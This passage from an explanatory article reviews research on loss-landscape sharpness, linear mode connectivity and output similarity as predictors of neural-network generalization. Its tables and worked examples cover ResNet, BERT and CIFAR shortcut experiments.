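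The paper also derives an upper bound on test error that depends on sharpness. Such a bound limits how high a network's test error can be, but it can't be used to rank networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that similar bounds increase with VC dimension, a measure of model capacity, yet in practice networks with a higher VC dimension typically have lower test error.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found many sharper networks that generalized better. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds per setting and measured sharpness in two ways that layer rescaling doesn't affect. Higher values mean sharper for both, despite the name of the second. The training accuracies below come from adding the reported gap to the test accuracy:

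| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | about 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | about 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | about 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

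Here the ranking is almost the reverse of the one expected from the flatness argument. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat regions, made the solutions sharper by these measures.

The size of the effect is less informative than it looks, because the networks fit the training data to different degrees. The Fisher-Rao norm is computed from gradients of the training loss, which shrink toward zero as the network's predicted probability for every correct training label approaches 1. The two sharpest settings are also the only ones with a noticeable number of training errors. Results on TinyImageNet, a harder data set, fit this explanation. Augmentation raised the Fisher-Rao norm 54-fold and left training accuracy at only about 71%, while test accuracy barely changed, from 50.3% to 50.8%.

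Sharper networks aren't consistently more accurate in these results either. On CIFAR-100, weight decay nearly tripled the Fisher-Rao norm and lowered test accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, SAM made the network slightly flatter and more accurate, which is consistent with the original argument.

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of unequal accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, and moved the circles closer together. All the networks classified the training and test data perfectly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When they instead randomized labels, which the networks then had to memorize, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can therefore reflect a tight boundary between classes, whether or not that boundary is correct.

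Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted their CIFAR networks along filter-normalized directions from −1 to 1. The regularized networks often looked broader in some directions, although their measured sharpness was higher. The researchers take this as a limitation of two-dimensional plots. The distance plotted probably matters too, because a basin can be steep near its centre and wide farther out. The Fisher-Rao norm describes the trained network itself, whereas the edge of the plot shows heavily damaged networks.

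### Text classifiers that learned different strategies

In at least one set of networks, connectivity between solutions predicted behaviour on new kinds of data, but sharpness, which describes the surroundings of a single solution, did not.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied BERT models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

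The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences from MNLI, the data set used for fine-tuning, but differed on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly conclude that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". On one part of HANS, accuracy across a pool of 100 fine-tuned models ranged from 5% to 55%.

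Juneja and colleagues took the five models that best resisted the shared-word shortcut and the five that resisted it least. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences along straight lines between these models in weight space. Models within each group were well connected, but lines between the groups crossed a loss barrier. The loss along these lines on familiar data therefore gave information about how the models would behave on unfamiliar data.

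All the models were grouped using the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any part of the segment between two models. It can detect hills that the usual barrier misses. Suppose the loss along a segment is 1 at the start, 0 a quarter of the way along, 0.3 in the middle, 0 at three quarters and 1 at the end. The barrier between the endpoints is 0 because the loss never exceeds 1, but the convexity gap is at least 0.3 because of the hill between the two low points.

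Clustering the models by this gap produced two groups, and a model's group predicted its resistance to the shared-word shortcut much better than its sharpness did. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew their 50 BERT models from the same pool and found a correlation of at most 0.04 between sharpness and test error. Both studies suggest that sharpness is a poor predictor of which strategy these models learned.

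The two groups made different mistakes. Models in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, but tended to predict that a sentence implies any grammatical phrase inside it. Models in the smaller group made this mistake less often, but tended to predict that one sentence implies another when the two share words. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in a paraphrase task and a grammaticality task. Being linearly connected to many other models is therefore not a sign that a model is good, because models that make the same kind of mistake are also connected.

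"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" describes its groups of fine-tuned models as separate basins that trap training. The evidence is that models near the centre of a group stayed in it as fine-tuning continued, while some near the boundary drifted into the larger group. The barriers alone wouldn't establish this, because they may be only apparent. Two other results limit the conclusion. Ordinary distance between the weights gave similar groups, so the barriers may reveal little beyond how far apart the models are. Performance on ordinary MNLI sentences also differed somewhat between the groups, so their behaviour differed on familiar data as well as unfamiliar data.

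### Equal loss with different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) controlled which strategy a network would learn. They added a 3-by-3 box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images mostly learned to find the box, which is easier than recognizing the object, while networks trained on the original images ignored it. To tell the two kinds apart, Lubana and colleagues tested them on images with the box removed, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but a different object behind it.

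A trained quadratic curve connected the two kinds of network with little loss of accuracy on images with boxes, but a straight segment didn't, even after the researchers reordered neurons to match. The networks' responses to the altered images changed along the curve, so the flat part of the landscape contained both networks that use the box and networks that don't.

This can happen because the loss depends only on the model's outputs on the data set. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ its background. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the correct output is x₁, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The training loss is therefore zero along the whole straight line from (1, 0), which uses only shape, to (0, 1), which uses only background.

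On test examples where the background has the opposite sign, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model a fraction t of the way along the line outputs 1 − 2t instead of 1, so its squared error is 4t². This error rises from 0 to 4 along the path, even though the training loss is flat. A flat path can thus lead from a network that generalizes to one that doesn't. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that rising curvature along such paths might keep training away from the end that generalizes poorly.

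The example also shows that linearly connected networks can use different cues, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge for linear models. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss segment connects two solutions, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, the solutions must respond differently to some change in the input. They prove this only for a simplified model with one hidden layer.

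The barrier between their independently trained networks is weak evidence for the conjecture, because even ResNet-18s trained in the same way had a barrier after their neurons were reordered, until Jordan and colleagues corrected the shrunken activations. Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because the two networks start with their neurons in the same order. Lubana and colleagues took networks that depended on a box in the images and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually stayed linearly connected to the originals and still depended on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box.

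They then built a fine-tuning method, CBFT, that deliberately creates such a barrier. One term pushes the loss toward 1 at random points on the segment back to the original network. Another makes the network represent images of a class similarly with and without boxes. The table gives test accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks that originally trained with boxes on 60% of the images and were then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without them:

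| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The three networks perform nearly equally on images without boxes. But after ordinary fine-tuning, a misplaced box lowers accuracy to about 20%, while CBFT removes almost all dependence on the box.

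The success of CBFT doesn't show that the barrier is responsible, since the second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues report that both terms were important. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images had boxes, the fine-tuned network still predicted the class indicated by the box in 46% of images whose object didn't match it.

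### Sharpness, connectivity and similarity together

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, asked whether several measurements predict test accuracy better than sharpness does. They trained thousands of networks, mainly ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10, with different batch sizes. For each setting they trained five networks and measured:

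- the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian
- the training error along a trained Bezier curve between two of the networks
- the similarity of the networks' outputs

The similarity measure compares which inputs each network treats alike. It uses blends of training images, because networks that fit the original images perfectly would agree on those anyway. None of the measurements needs test data.

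Yang and colleagues sorted the results into phases, which they illustrate with drawings of landscapes that are cartoons, not slices:

| Phase | Sharpness | Trained curve between networks | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | barrier | high |
| II | high | no barrier, but poorly trained endpoints | high |
| III | low | barrier | low |
| IV | low | no barrier | low |

Test accuracy was highest in the part of phase IV where the networks' outputs were most similar. Sharpness alone could not identify that part. Networks in phase III had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues as the phase IV networks with less similar outputs, but lower test accuracy. Wide networks trained with very little weight decay had an extremely small Hessian trace, although more weight decay usually improves generalization.

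When Yang and colleagues randomized 10% of the training labels, some of the narrower networks did better on test data in the sharp phases, I and II, than in the flat phase, III. Networks in the flat phase had fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones. This happened at a constant learning rate, and Yang and colleagues attribute it partly to too little exploration at low noise.

The measurements also responded differently to changes in the data. With more randomized labels, the curves between networks developed higher barriers, while the Hessian hardly changed once the training loss was small. With more training images, test accuracy and similarity both rose, but the Hessian grew and connectivity got worse, so those two measurements would have wrongly predicted lower accuracy.

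This is good evidence that sharpness leaves out something important, but weaker evidence that all three measurements are necessary. Yang and colleagues never observed networks with similar outputs and a barrier between them, so in their experiments high similarity already implied good connectivity. They also identified the phases by inspecting maps of the results and didn't test a fixed rule on new architectures.

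Similarity between networks is a limited predictor of generalization, because networks can agree with one another and still be wrong on new kinds of data. Accurate networks do have to agree, since two networks that are each right on 95% of images must give the same label on at least 90%. But networks trained on the images with boxes would agree because they all relied on the box, and they would all fail when it moved.
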